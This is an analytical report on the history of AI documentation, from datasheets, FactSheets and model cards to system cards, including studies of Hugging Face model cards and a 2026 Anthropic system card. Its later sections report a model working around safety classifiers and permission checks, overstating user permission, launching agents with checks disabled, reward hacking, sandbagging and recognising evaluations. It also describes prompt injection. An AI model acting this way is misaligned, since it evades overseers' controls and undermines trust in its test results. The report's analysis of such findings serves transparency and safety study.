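"FactSheets" is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which is common in telecommunications and transport. In this document, a company assures its customers that a product meets a stated standard, usually based on its own tests. Certification is stricter because an outside body has to do the testing. Under US consumer product rules, manufacturers can often declare compliance themselves, but an approved laboratory has to test children's products.

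The comparison is imperfect because machine learning had no agreed standard for a service to conform to. Arnold and colleagues recognised this and wanted the field to specify its measures and test conditions precisely, so that suppliers could not choose ones that made their services look good. Customers could then repeat the tests, and compulsory outside testing might be unnecessary.

The proposed questions cover purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (a record of the data and model versions that an auditor could follow). Under safety, suppliers report known biases, fairness between groups, whether the service can explain its outputs, and how accuracy holds up as real-world data diverges from the training data. They also report any consent from the people concerned and whether someone harmed by the service can seek redress. Under security, they describe how someone could attack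 or abuse the service, which uses are unsuitable and how they prevent them. They also report tests against deliberate attacks, how they protect users' data and their plan for a breach.

Arnold and colleagues completed a sample for an invented fingerprint checker that controls entry to call centres. The checker rejects 6% of correct fingerprints when it is set to accept no more than 1% of wrong ones, and 12.4% when it is set to accept none. The invented supplier admits that the service works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour, and that those it fails have no means of redress. Its fairness test found no systematic differences, but covered only its own employees and other office workers in the same building, who are a poor sample for detecting a problem that affects manual labourers. Only a reader who compared the answers on manual labour and fairness testing,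 which are far apart in the document, would see how little the test could show.

Suppliers could also answer "proprietary", as the invented company did when asked how it monitors the service for declining accuracy. In other respects the proposal was stricter than the model card. Suppliers could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove them, and every change to the service would require a new version. This would take a lot of work, so Arnold and colleagues hoped software would eventually produce nearly the entire document while the service was being built.

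System cards later covered much of what Arnold and colleagues listed under security, including misuse, attacks, unsuitable uses and safeguards. Like a FactSheet, they describe a deployed system and rely heavily on the developer's own tests. But Arnold and colleagues did not ask suppliers to measure how much harm a hostile user could do with the service, set a capability threshold in advance or justify the decision to release it. They also counted fairness and explainability as parts of safety, whereas much of the safety reporting in system cards concerns severe harm. Comparing the length of the two documents' safety sections would therefore show little about how coverage of fairness changed.

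These similarities do not show that frontier developers borrowed from IBM, because anyone documenting a deployed service has reason to cover abuse and attacks. A citation in an early system card, or an account by someone who designed one, would be better evidence. Citations do link some of the 2018 frameworks. The FactSheets paper, for example, cited the datasheet proposal and asked suppliers to attach a datasheet for each training dataset or answer the datasheet's questions themselves.

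### ABOUT ML and the internal audit

The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and civil society groups, tried to bring the many documentation templates together through a project called ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles). According to Gebru and colleagues, the project set out to write industry-wide guidance that built on datasheets, model cards and FactSheets. It held a workshop in April 2019.

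Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Appendix* (2021) includes a list of questions copied from the published proposals. The organisation called the list incomplete, invited the public to suggest additions and said it might later distil a single set of common questions. A team could use the list to see the questions in one place, but still had to choose among those that overlapped.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, were more interested in what a company does with its documents. Five of the team, including Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, had also worked on the model card. They described an audit that a company's own staff carry out while a product is in development, in five stages:

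1. In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm.
2. In mapping, they work out who is building it and who has a stake in it.
3. In artifact collection, they gather the records of its development, including model cards and datasheets.
4. In testing, they look for failures and rank the risks.
5. In reflection, they weigh the results against the company's ethical principles, plan how to reduce the risks and write a report.

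A model card is one piece of evidence in an internal audit, and its readers can still delay or change the product. Internal auditors can also see code and data that companies rarely show to outsiders, but they work for the company they are auditing, and the public may never see their report. The audit is closer than the other frameworks to the release decision that a system card reports, but it is read first by the people making that decision.

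### How the frameworks compare, and who used them

| Framework | Describes | Who fills it in | When | Main readers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A language dataset | Its creators, then later users | At creation, and in each later paper | Researchers and developers | Nine parts, plus a short summary |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | A table of data | Anyone with the data | Before building a model | People choosing data | Interactive web page, partly automated |
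| Datasheet | Any dataset | Its creators | At each stage, from planning to upkeep | The creators and later users | Written answers to seven groups of questions |
| FactSheet | A whole AI service | The supplier | During development and after every change | Customers | Answers to five groups of questions, ideally automated |
| ABOUT ML | The machine-learning life cycle | Organisations that follow the guidance | Throughout | People who write documentation | Guidance and a list of published questions |
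| Internal audit | A product and its development | The company's own auditors | Before release | The company's decision-makers | Five stages ending in a report |

Datasheets have the broadest record of early use. According to Gebru and colleagues, by January 2020 academic researchers had released several datasets with datasheets, and Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun internal trials. Google had also published a shorter version, called a data card, with its Open Images collection. Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet themselves, and some of them worked at Google and Microsoft. They do not say how many teams took part in the trials or whether the trials continued.

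Others have since adopted datasheets. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) contains a retrospective datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models. Lacuna Fund's *Dataset Hosting and Documentation Guidance* (2024), written for its grant recipients, lists a datasheet, a metadata file and a permanent identifier among the items that accompany a dataset.

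Data statements found a smaller audience among language researchers. Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide V2* (2021) refers to "significant interest and uptake" in the first two years, but the lab helped develop the format. At an online workshop in May 2020, 38 people from 16 countries practised writing data statements for 29 datasets. McMillan-Major and colleagues used their comments to revise the template, then compared it with the datasheet to find further gaps. According to Tech Policy Lab, the second version has 17 elements, including new ones for limitations, ethical review, distribution and maintenance. A third version followed in 2024, so its creators still maintain the format, though this doesn't show that many people use it.

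The nutrition label's creators also revised it to include intended uses, and IBM began to develop FactSheet templates for individual project teams. Others combined elements of several proposals, for example in the data and model card templates for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and GEM, a benchmark for text generation. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) is a case study of these templates. A framework's uptake is hard to count because its ideas can spread without its name.

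Even so, these examples are far from routine use across the field. Gebru and colleagues gave the most detailed explanation. Writing a datasheet takes time, and they thought creators would probably do it only if it fitted into their existing workflow, which differs between teams. Some datasets change too often for a fixed document. Many developers assemble data from the web, where they cannot ask people about their backgrounds or obtain consent. Candid answers may also reveal trade secrets or create legal risk. These observations are plausible and come from people who had worked with product teams, but nobody had compared teams that adopted a framework with teams that declined.

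Incentives probably mattered too. Arnold and colleagues expected customers to reward suppliers who published FactSheets, and peer pressure to make other suppliers follow, as happened with energy labels on appliances. This works only if customers ask for the document and can choose another supplier if they don't get it. A grant-maker can ask for a datasheet as part of the work it pays for, but none of these frameworks obliged a company to document its own commercial product.

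## How developers adopted the model card and turned it into the system card

The model card spread further than the other formats of its time, partly because the model-sharing site Hugging Face made it part of every model's page. Large AI laboratories also adopted it, for models that they increasingly kept on their own servers. By 2023 some of these laboratories were publishing system cards.

### The Hugging Face model card

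Anyone with an account can upload a trained model to Hugging Face. The files go into a shared folder called a repository. If the repository includes a text file called README.md, the site shows that file on the model's page under the label "Model card". Hugging Face also publishes a guidebook on what to write and a tool that lets people fill in a form instead of formatting the text themselves. But the site doesn't check the file's content or structure, as Bhat and colleagues noted, so a single sentence gets the same label as a complete card.

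The usual sections cover training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, how to cite the model and how to start using it. Fuller cards divide the uses into direct use, downstream use (building the model into something else) and misuse or out-of-scope use. Environmental impact and sample code are additions to the 2019 template. None of the usual sections corresponds to the template's sections on factors and quantitative analyses, where Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each group of people. Developers who have such results can put them under evaluation, but the heading doesn't indicate that they are expected.

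### What 32,111 cards contained

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022 and found 32,111 model cards. That is 42.8% of the repositories, the share given in a figure caption, although the paper's text gives 44.2%. Two of the researchers worked for Hugging Face.

Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, and many of the undocumented ones may have been experiments that their makers never expected anyone else to use. The download figure does not show that cards attract users, because a well-known developer may write a card and also draw users for other reasons.

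To see which sections people had filled in, Liang and colleagues used software that searched each card for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

| Section filled in | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The average card had 191 words, and the average for the top 100 models was 521, or about one page. So only the most popular models typically had cards of the length Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

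Software wrote most of the environmental sections. Of the 639 cards with such a section, 542 contained standard text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model for the user and draft part of its card. The other 97 made up 0.3% of all the cards. The environmental and training sections became more common over time, while the other sections became rarer. Gebru and colleagues had worried that automation would take away the chance to reflect, and that may be true here too, but cards made without these tools almost always left out emissions.

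Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences in four of the sections by theme. In the sections on limitations, 30.1% discussed the data, such as bias in unfiltered text from the internet, and 27.2% discussed the model, such as the longest text it could handle. Most sections on uses explained what the model was for, but only 8.1% mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses. Among the 100 most downloaded models, nearly nine in ten of the sections on limitations contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was not a tool for medical diagnosis, compared with about one in nine across all cards.

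Only 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section, and the software recognised test results in 26.9% of those sections, or about 4% of all cards, though it may have missed results under other headings. The results were usually averages over a whole test set. Liang and colleagues did not count how many cards broke them down by group, but the share must have been very small. Most developers on Hugging Face had never reported fairness results, and tests for dangerous capabilities cannot have displaced such results there, because those tests do not appear among the themes that Liang and colleagues found.

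### Whether a better card attracts users

Developers would have a reason to write model cards if the cards led more people to use their models. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding cards to 42 popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote the new cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

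Downloads can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a card, so the researchers also followed 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They estimated the effect by subtracting the change in downloads of these comparison models from the change for the models with new cards, a method known as difference-in-differences. In the later batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no clear change. In the earlier and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% with a new card and by 2.4% without one.

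Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday had hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could explain the difference between the batches. The experiment does not show whether developers gain any users by documenting their models.

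The 40-minute writing time may be the more useful result, because it suggests that even someone who did not build a model can describe it quickly. But the writer could use only existing information. Testing a model on different groups of people requires suitable data labeled by group, which takes longer than 40 minutes to produce.

### What people leave out, and an attempt to prompt them

Bhat and colleagues read 132 documents rather than relying on a keyword search, which can find a section but can't show whether its content is useful. They read 50 cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies and, for comparison, 30 GitHub descriptions that didn't mention model cards. One researcher checked each document against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the 2019 template.

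For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents contained the information. Of the documents, 32% mentioned situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support what they wrote about ethics.

The companies' cards scored highest on 11 of the questions and the GitHub cards on eight. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much information, on average, as the GitHub descriptions that were not model cards, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Bhat and colleagues concluded that labelling a file "Model card" had not led people to follow the template. The developers on GitHub had chosen the format themselves, so they were probably more willing to do the work it required.

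Popularity made no significant difference in Bhat and colleagues' sample, but every Hugging Face model in it had more than 5,000 downloads a month, so they were comparing very popular models with fairly popular ones. In their larger study, Liang and colleagues found that cards among the top 100 were much longer than average, but that average includes thousands of models that hardly anyone used. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

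The answers also varied in quality, which yes-or-no questions do not measure. One card described its model as a Dutch language model but did not specify whether it suited news, reviews or transcribed speech. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, warned that the model might miss objects that were smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden or in dim light. Quality could vary even within one company. Salesforce's card for its language model CTRL described outside reviews before release and the steps taken against misuse. Its card for a marketing tool said the company had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not mention testing whether this had worked. Another 45 of the 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its key information.

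Bhat and colleagues thought that people neglected the template because they wrote documentation last, under pressure to ship. They built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code. DocML displays the template's sections in a panel beside the code while the developer is still building the model. Clicking on a section opens a space for it in the same file as the code, and the developer can export the finished card. The team tested DocML with 16 people and reported that data scientists who used it thought more carefully about ethical concerns and their model's context. Gebru and colleagues had similarly seen that datasheet questions worked better when each came at the matching stage of the work. A short laboratory study cannot show whether people would still fill in the sections months later, with a deadline approaching.

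### The GPT-2 and GPT-3 model cards

OpenAI was among the first large laboratories to use the format. It released GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text it is given, in stages during 2019. The largest version came out in November, ten months after the conference in Atlanta, with a model card beside the code on GitHub. OpenAI said it published the card "to give people a sense of the issues inherent to language models".

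The card is short and keeps part of the template's structure, including basic details, a contact form, and primary, secondary and out-of-scope uses. According to passages that Hugging Face copied into its own GPT-2 card, the intended users were AI researchers and practitioners. OpenAI also expected people to use the model for writing help, fiction and games.

The treatment of out-of-scope uses changed when OpenAI applied the template to a general-purpose model. Mitchell and colleagues could rule out a specific task for their smile detector, such as recognising emotions. OpenAI did not support any use that required the text to be true, because the model could not distinguish fact from fiction. It also advised against using the model in systems that interact with people unless the deployers first studied the biases relevant to their use, according to another Hugging Face card for GPT-2. The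 2019 template had assigned such testing to the developer. OpenAI had a good reason to pass on some of this work, since it could not know what others would build, but if a deployer skipped the study, nobody would have any results for that use.

The GPT-3 card, from September 2020, describes a model that outsiders could not download. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers through an API (a connection between one program and another) and received text in return. Xu and Mustafaraj (2024), in *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI’s GPT Models*, found that OpenAI expanded the intended uses in this card to include commercial products but defined the prohibited uses only vaguely, as those that "cause societal harms". The card was the first of the documents they studied to describe how OpenAI would review customers' applications, from first API access to monitoring after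 launch.

OpenAI could change this review without changing the model, and it did relax it. In October 2022 it stopped requiring customers to get approval before launching an application, and in November it dropped the registration requirement too. For information on bias, OpenAI referred people to the card and to the GPT-3 paper, which included some tests for bias. It listed usage guidelines and work with customers among its remedies. The document was still called a model card, but it now also covered the service around the model.

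Other laboratories put the card in an appendix to a research paper. DeepMind did this for its language model Gopher in 2021, and Google and Meta did it for PaLM and OPT in 2022. An appendix is convenient for researchers, who are already reading the paper, but it is less likely to reach the people affected by a model, who were among Mitchell and colleagues' intended readers.

### The first system cards

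Meta used the name "system card" in February 2022, in a blog post by Nekesha Green and colleagues about a new way to explain how AI systems work. Chavez Procope and colleagues described the idea at greater length in a paper the same year. They wrote about ranking, such as choosing the order of posts in an Instagram feed. Several models contribute to that order, along with ordinary software that filters and combines their predictions. A user could not learn from separate model cards why one post appeared above another, so Meta described the parts and how they worked together. Meta was explaining a system already in use, which had little to do with deciding whether to release it.

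OpenAI used the name "system card" in April 2022 for a document about DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. The file on GitHub has that name, but the document's title is "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations". The preview was open only to a small number of trusted users. By mid-May they had created more than 3 million images, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that the company would begin admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. The wider beta followed in July. The document therefore had to cover a particular release, with its own users and rules, and OpenAI could revise those rules as it learned how people used the product.

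A press report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about harm from AI, contrasted this with GPT-3, which OpenAI had made available to some commercial customers while academics were still probing it for bias. The report also quoted a warning from the DALL·E 2 document that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest more in related technologies. Error rates don't measure that concern, which would apply even if the product never made a mistake.

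The GPT-4 system card followed in March 2023. It was 30 pages long, compared with the one or two pages proposed for a model card. According to Xu and Mustafaraj, 17 pages cover 12 safety challenges, including false statements presented as fact, harmful content, privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance on the model, and the risk of speeding up AI development. Another four and a half pages describe how OpenAI trained the model to refuse certain requests and make fewer false statements, and how it compared results from before and after. The document also covers monitoring, which uses classifiers to help detect violations of the usage policies.

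Much of the GPT-4 system card was new for a document descended from the model card. OpenAI reported on attempts to make the model cause harm, including an outside test of whether it could act autonomously, and on safeguards it had already put in place. But it disclosed almost nothing about the training data or the model's size, and even the expert red teamers could use GPT-4 only through a controlled API.

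### Why the subject changed from the model to the system

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) shows the change most clearly. It has 22 pages, including references and sample images, and covers the safeguards first, then early access, tests and red teaming, and then 11 topics, from sexual content and bias to weapons and copyright. In a footnote, OpenAI writes that the document "takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards" and cites Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's blog post and the DALL·E 2 document. The references do not include IBM's FactSheets, which also described a whole service. This makes it less likely that FactSheets directly influenced OpenAI's system cards, though one reference list cannot rule it out.

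DALL·E 3 reached most people through ChatGPT, where several programs handle each request. ChatGPT may refuse the request, a classifier checks it, and other software compares its words with lists of blocked terms. ChatGPT then rewrites the request in more detail, removes the names of public figures, and sends it to the image model. Another classifier checks the image and can block it before the user sees it.

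OpenAI tested the finished product with 500 requests from an early trial that were likely to result in pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image generation component (including its output filter) refused another 29.0%, and about 0.7% resulted in a picture of a public figure. A test of the image model alone could have shown how readily it draws public figures, but not how often a ChatGPT user would get such a picture.

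OpenAI treated some problems of representation in a similar way. In the early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. One remedy was to have ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to vague requests. OpenAI compared six ways of doing this, which scored between 60.8 and 77.1 on an internal measure meant only for comparing them. It chose one that scored 64.0 because the higher-scoring ones required a second program to rewrite the request, which would have made the product slower and more complex. A card limited to the image model would not have covered this comparison, since the six versions differed only in how other programs rewrote the request.

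OpenAI still reports the kinds of error rates listed in the 2019 template, but now for a safeguard. It gives true and false positive rates for the classifier that detects sexual images. On a set of 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the first version caught one and the final version caught 50. These figures help in judging the classifier, but OpenAI did not break them down by the gender or skin colour of the people shown, although it noted that the unfiltered model was especially prone to sexualise women.

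General-purpose models and restricted access also help explain the change. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can limit who uses it, watch for abuse and change the safeguards within days, and a description of the model alone omits these measures. The developer of a model with many uses also has to consider people who want to do harm, and a filter or a suspended account can stop some of them when training has failed to. Companies can document these safeguards without saying less about the model, since a system card could contain a complete model card as its first chapter.

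A system card has its own disadvantages. Its results apply only to the configuration tested. OpenAI's red teamers tested DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, which in some cases had different safeguards and could give different results, but the examples in the card come from ChatGPT. A business using the API would learn less from them. Developers can also change the system without releasing a new version of the model, for example by editing a list of blocked words. System cards are harder to compare than model cards because a low rate of harmful output may come from a model that rarely produces it or from a strict filter around a model that often does.

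### Nine OpenAI documents from 2018 to 2023

Xu and Mustafaraj examined what readers gained and lost as OpenAI's documents changed. They studied nine documents: the research papers or technical reports for GPT-1 to GPT-4, the GPT-2 and GPT-3 model cards, the GPT-4 system card, a report on the staged release of GPT-2, and a summary of a conference discussion on GPT-3. They looked for nine subjects, grouped into three areas, in each document. They also followed changes to OpenAI's usage policies.

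| Area | Subdomain | What changed by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Organisational structure | A list of authors grew into three pages of credits by task |
| Governance | Development process | Detail increased up to GPT-3, then almost disappeared |
| Governance | Release protocol | OpenAI explained its decisions fully for GPT-2 and much less afterwards |
| Model | Limitations | Scattered remarks became a long, organised account |
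| Model | Mitigations | OpenAI went from none, to proposals, to measures in use |
| Model | Explainability | OpenAI acknowledged the problem but offered little analysis |
| Application | Intended uses | Guidance became more detailed and easier to follow |
| Application | Monitoring and regulation | OpenAI described more of the process, but not how accurate its classifiers were |
| Application | Impact assessment | OpenAI discussed many more harms, with little evidence from real use |

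They considered three levels of depth for each subdomain. Availability is whether the information is comprehensive. Accessibility is whether it is clear, for instance through concrete examples and good organisation. Awareness is whether the developer recognises the consequences for society and gives people what they need to make decisions, including a proper justification for anything it withholds. For example, a list of a model's limitations would provide some availability, an example of each would improve accessibility, and a discussion of who might suffer would show awareness.

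Their main finding is that OpenAI wrote more clearly and fully about uses and limitations but disclosed less about how it made its models. Page counts support the first part. The GPT-3 paper has about one and a half pages on limitations and five on broader impacts, together about 15% of the document. For GPT-4, the 17 pages on safety challenges make up about 36%. Xu and Mustafaraj count these 17 pages under both limitations and impact assessment, so the two improvements in the table partly overlap, but the share of the document covering these topics still more than doubled.

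The evidence for the second part comes mainly from GPT-4. Up to GPT-3, OpenAI published more about data sources, training and evaluation with each model, and it reported the computing resources that GPT-3 required. It withheld nearly all of this information for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. It planned to share more with some third parties but did not name them. The credits were longer than ever, but they listed data labellers only as "vendor-managed workers".

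The result for the release protocol is more surprising, because a system card accompanies a release and is a natural place to explain the decision behind it. For GPT-2, OpenAI explained why it was releasing the model in stages, what evidence it had considered and when each version would come out. Xu and Mustafaraj found no comparable account for GPT-4. In this early system card, OpenAI described the risks and its safeguards at length, but it did not make clear why the safeguards were enough to justify the release.

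The study covered only one company, and two researchers chose the subdomains and judged the documents without a numerical score. They left out blog posts and the models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which might show whether the loss of detail was sudden. Some of the change also comes from the documents' different purposes. GPT-1 was a research result with no customers, so its paper did not need rules for use. The nine subdomains do not include fairness, so the growth in pages on limitations gives little indication of whether OpenAI tested GPT-4 on different groups of people more or less than its predecessors.

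Xu and Mustafaraj suggested several causes, including public pressure for more information on harms and OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a "capped-profit" company, which gave it more reason to protect its methods. But OpenAI made that change in 2019 and still disclosed more about GPT-3 in 2020 than it had about GPT-2. If commercial motives explain its later silence, they probably took effect when its models became valuable products with close competitors, not through the change in legal form alone.

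## A 2026 system card compared with the 2019 template

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has at least 210 pages. Its executive summary is four pages long, twice the maximum that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for a whole model card. Fable and Mythos are the same language model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

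Anthropic has since published two more cards, which appear to follow a similar plan. The executive summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, opens with the same four subjects in the same order. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between their card's training summary and earlier ones. The cards vary more in length, and the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

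### How the pages divide

The page counts below are unofficial and based on the starting pages in the Fable 5.1 card's contents list, so each may be off by a page, and the appendix may be slightly longer. Each share is a fraction of the 200 pages from the introduction to page 210.

| Chapter | Pages | Share | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 3 | 1.5% | Training, crowd workers, usage policy, testing |
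| 2. Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | 15.5% | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risk from misalignment |
| 3. Cyber | 14 | 7% | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and safeguards against misuse |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | 9% | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias, elections |
| 5. Agentic safety | 13 | 6.5% | Misuse of agents, and attacks on them |
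| 6. Alignment assessment | 49 | 24.5% | Unwanted behaviour, honesty, ability to evade safeguards |
| 7. Model welfare assessment | 27 | 13.5% | The model's preferences and apparent distress |
| 8. Capabilities | 40 | 20% | Coding, science, office work, languages, health |
| 9. Appendix | 5 | 2.5% | Interview questions, and a blocklist for one benchmark |

The two chapters most concerned with dangerous capabilities, on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on cybersecurity, take up 45 pages, or less than a quarter of the card. Ordinary capabilities take up nearly as many pages. Other chapters contain related material, with about four pages on malicious use in the agentic safety chapter and about eight on the ability to evade safeguards in the alignment chapter. Including those pages would raise the share to between 28% and 29%.

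The "Bias and integrity evaluations" section is seven pages long. About three pages cover the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which tests whether a model's answers rely on social stereotypes. The rest cover politics and elections. Page counts are a crude guide to effort, because the results of a large bias test can fit in a small table while a list of interview questions takes several pages.

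### Where the nine original sections went

| 2019 section | Closest match in the Fable 5.1 card |
|---|---|
| Model details | The title page and introduction |
| Intended use | A short section that refers readers to a separate usage policy |
| Factors | No section, but tests in several languages and types of agent task |
| Metrics | No section, but explanations beside some of the tests |
| Evaluation data | No section, but benchmarks named beside their results |
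| Training data | One paragraph in the introduction |
| Quantitative analyses | Chapters 2 to 8 |
| Ethical considerations | No section, but related material in chapters 1 and 4 |
| Caveats and recommendations | No section, but caveats beside some of the results |

The introduction contains most of what remains of the template's descriptive sections. At three pages, it is not much longer than an entire 2019 card was meant to be. It covers the model's names, how Anthropic collected the training data, the model's knowledge cutoff (June 2026) and where to get support. It does not give the model's size or architecture.

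The biggest loss is the Factors section, which listed the factors that might matter and those the developer had tested, so readers could compare them. The Fable 5.1 card has neither list, but its introduction says that output quality varies by language, and two pages of the capabilities chapter cover multilingual tests. Another section divides results by whether an agent is writing code, operating a computer or browsing the web, which resembles the "environments" that Mitchell and colleagues counted as factors.

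The system card has less about groups of people. Its contents list has no heading for results by users' gender, ethnicity or age, though it has sections on child safety and mental health. The BBQ bias benchmark concerns the people mentioned in a question, not the people asking it. The toxicity classifier's card has a similar gap.

A new difficulty is knowing which version of the model each result describes. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public will experience. It also uses a "helpful-only" version, trained without safeguards, and snapshots from different points in training. Each section identifies the configuration tested, but the introduction describes Mythos in one place as having some of Fable's safeguards relaxed and in another as having none of those safeguards. This inconsistency matters to anyone who wants to apply a Mythos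 result to Fable.

The 2026 card has much more evidence on some topics that would fall under the template's Ethical Considerations section, such as how the model responds to users who mention suicide. It also has a paragraph on crowd workers, which is closer to the datasheet's question about pay than to anything in the template. Anthropic writes that it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" but gives no amounts.

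Caveats now tend to appear next to the results they qualify, which is probably an improvement. For example, Anthropic tested how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell in a range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models, and its targets were simulated people. A reader who saw the score 130 pages before these caveats could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The card covers the template's recommendations less well, with no section on what a business should test before using the model.

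### Chapters with no ancestor in 2019

The longest chapter, the alignment assessment, examines whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. The 2019 template measured how often a model failed at its task, while this chapter often deals with a model completing its task in ways nobody authorised. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks turned off. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses (100 per million). Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's work, not to pursue a goal of its own.

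The evidence in this chapter includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour, tests of honesty and analysis of the model's internal workings. The chapter also has a one-page review of the assessment by Claude itself. The subsections of a seven-page section titled "Training data review" cover behaviour in training exercises, such as lying and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), so the section is not equivalent to the template's Training Data section.

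Several parts of the alignment assessment discuss whether the model recognises an evaluation, though tests of this have no separate chapter. Unlike a smile detector, a language model might notice that a test scenario looks artificial and behave better because of it, so good behaviour in a test would be weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The card therefore covers remarks the model made during training about being graded, and possible sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

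The problem may be growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Besides evaluations, it relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and study of the model's internals. A transcript shows suspicion only when the model voices it, so transcripts alone could not rule out that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

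The agentic safety chapter covers models that take actions, such as running programs or clicking through websites. Someone may ask an agent to do harm, or may hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. Neither risk mattered much for a classifier that only output labels. The results depend heavily on which safeguards are switched on. Among the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the refusal rate describes the model more than the system customers get.

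The chapter on model welfare is the furthest from the original proposal, which considered harm only to people. It covers whether the model itself might have interests that matter. Anthropic's methods include automated interviews, choices between tasks and a count of how often the model expresses distress during training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 viewed its circumstances mildly positively. But the model's most frequent concern was that its answers might not be valid, because training could have taught it to answer positively. This is a serious problem for the interviews, and more questions of the same kind are unlikely to solve it. Including four pages of questions in the appendix, model welfare takes up about 31 pages, ten times as many as BBQ.

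The card also gives Anthropic's judgement of the overall risk, which the 2019 template left to an earlier review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument about misalignment in eight main claims, and the card updates that argument. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The September card repeats the new estimate and the reason for it, but readers need the report to check the argument behind the change.

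Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of its own tests for the Opus 5.5 card. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

### Documents from other developers

Anthropic's cards are unusual in some respects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documents from five developers and described the emphasis of each in a sentence. The table compares four of these descriptions with the contents of the Fable 5.1 card. A dash means that the description does not mention the subject, though the document may still cover it.

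| Subject | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google, Gemini 3 | xAI, Grok 4.1 | Meta, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, briefly | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Architecture | No section | – | Yes | – | – |
| Environmental impact | No section | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Severe or dual-use risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Model welfare | Yes | – | – | – | – |
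| Bias or fairness | Yes | – | – | – | – |

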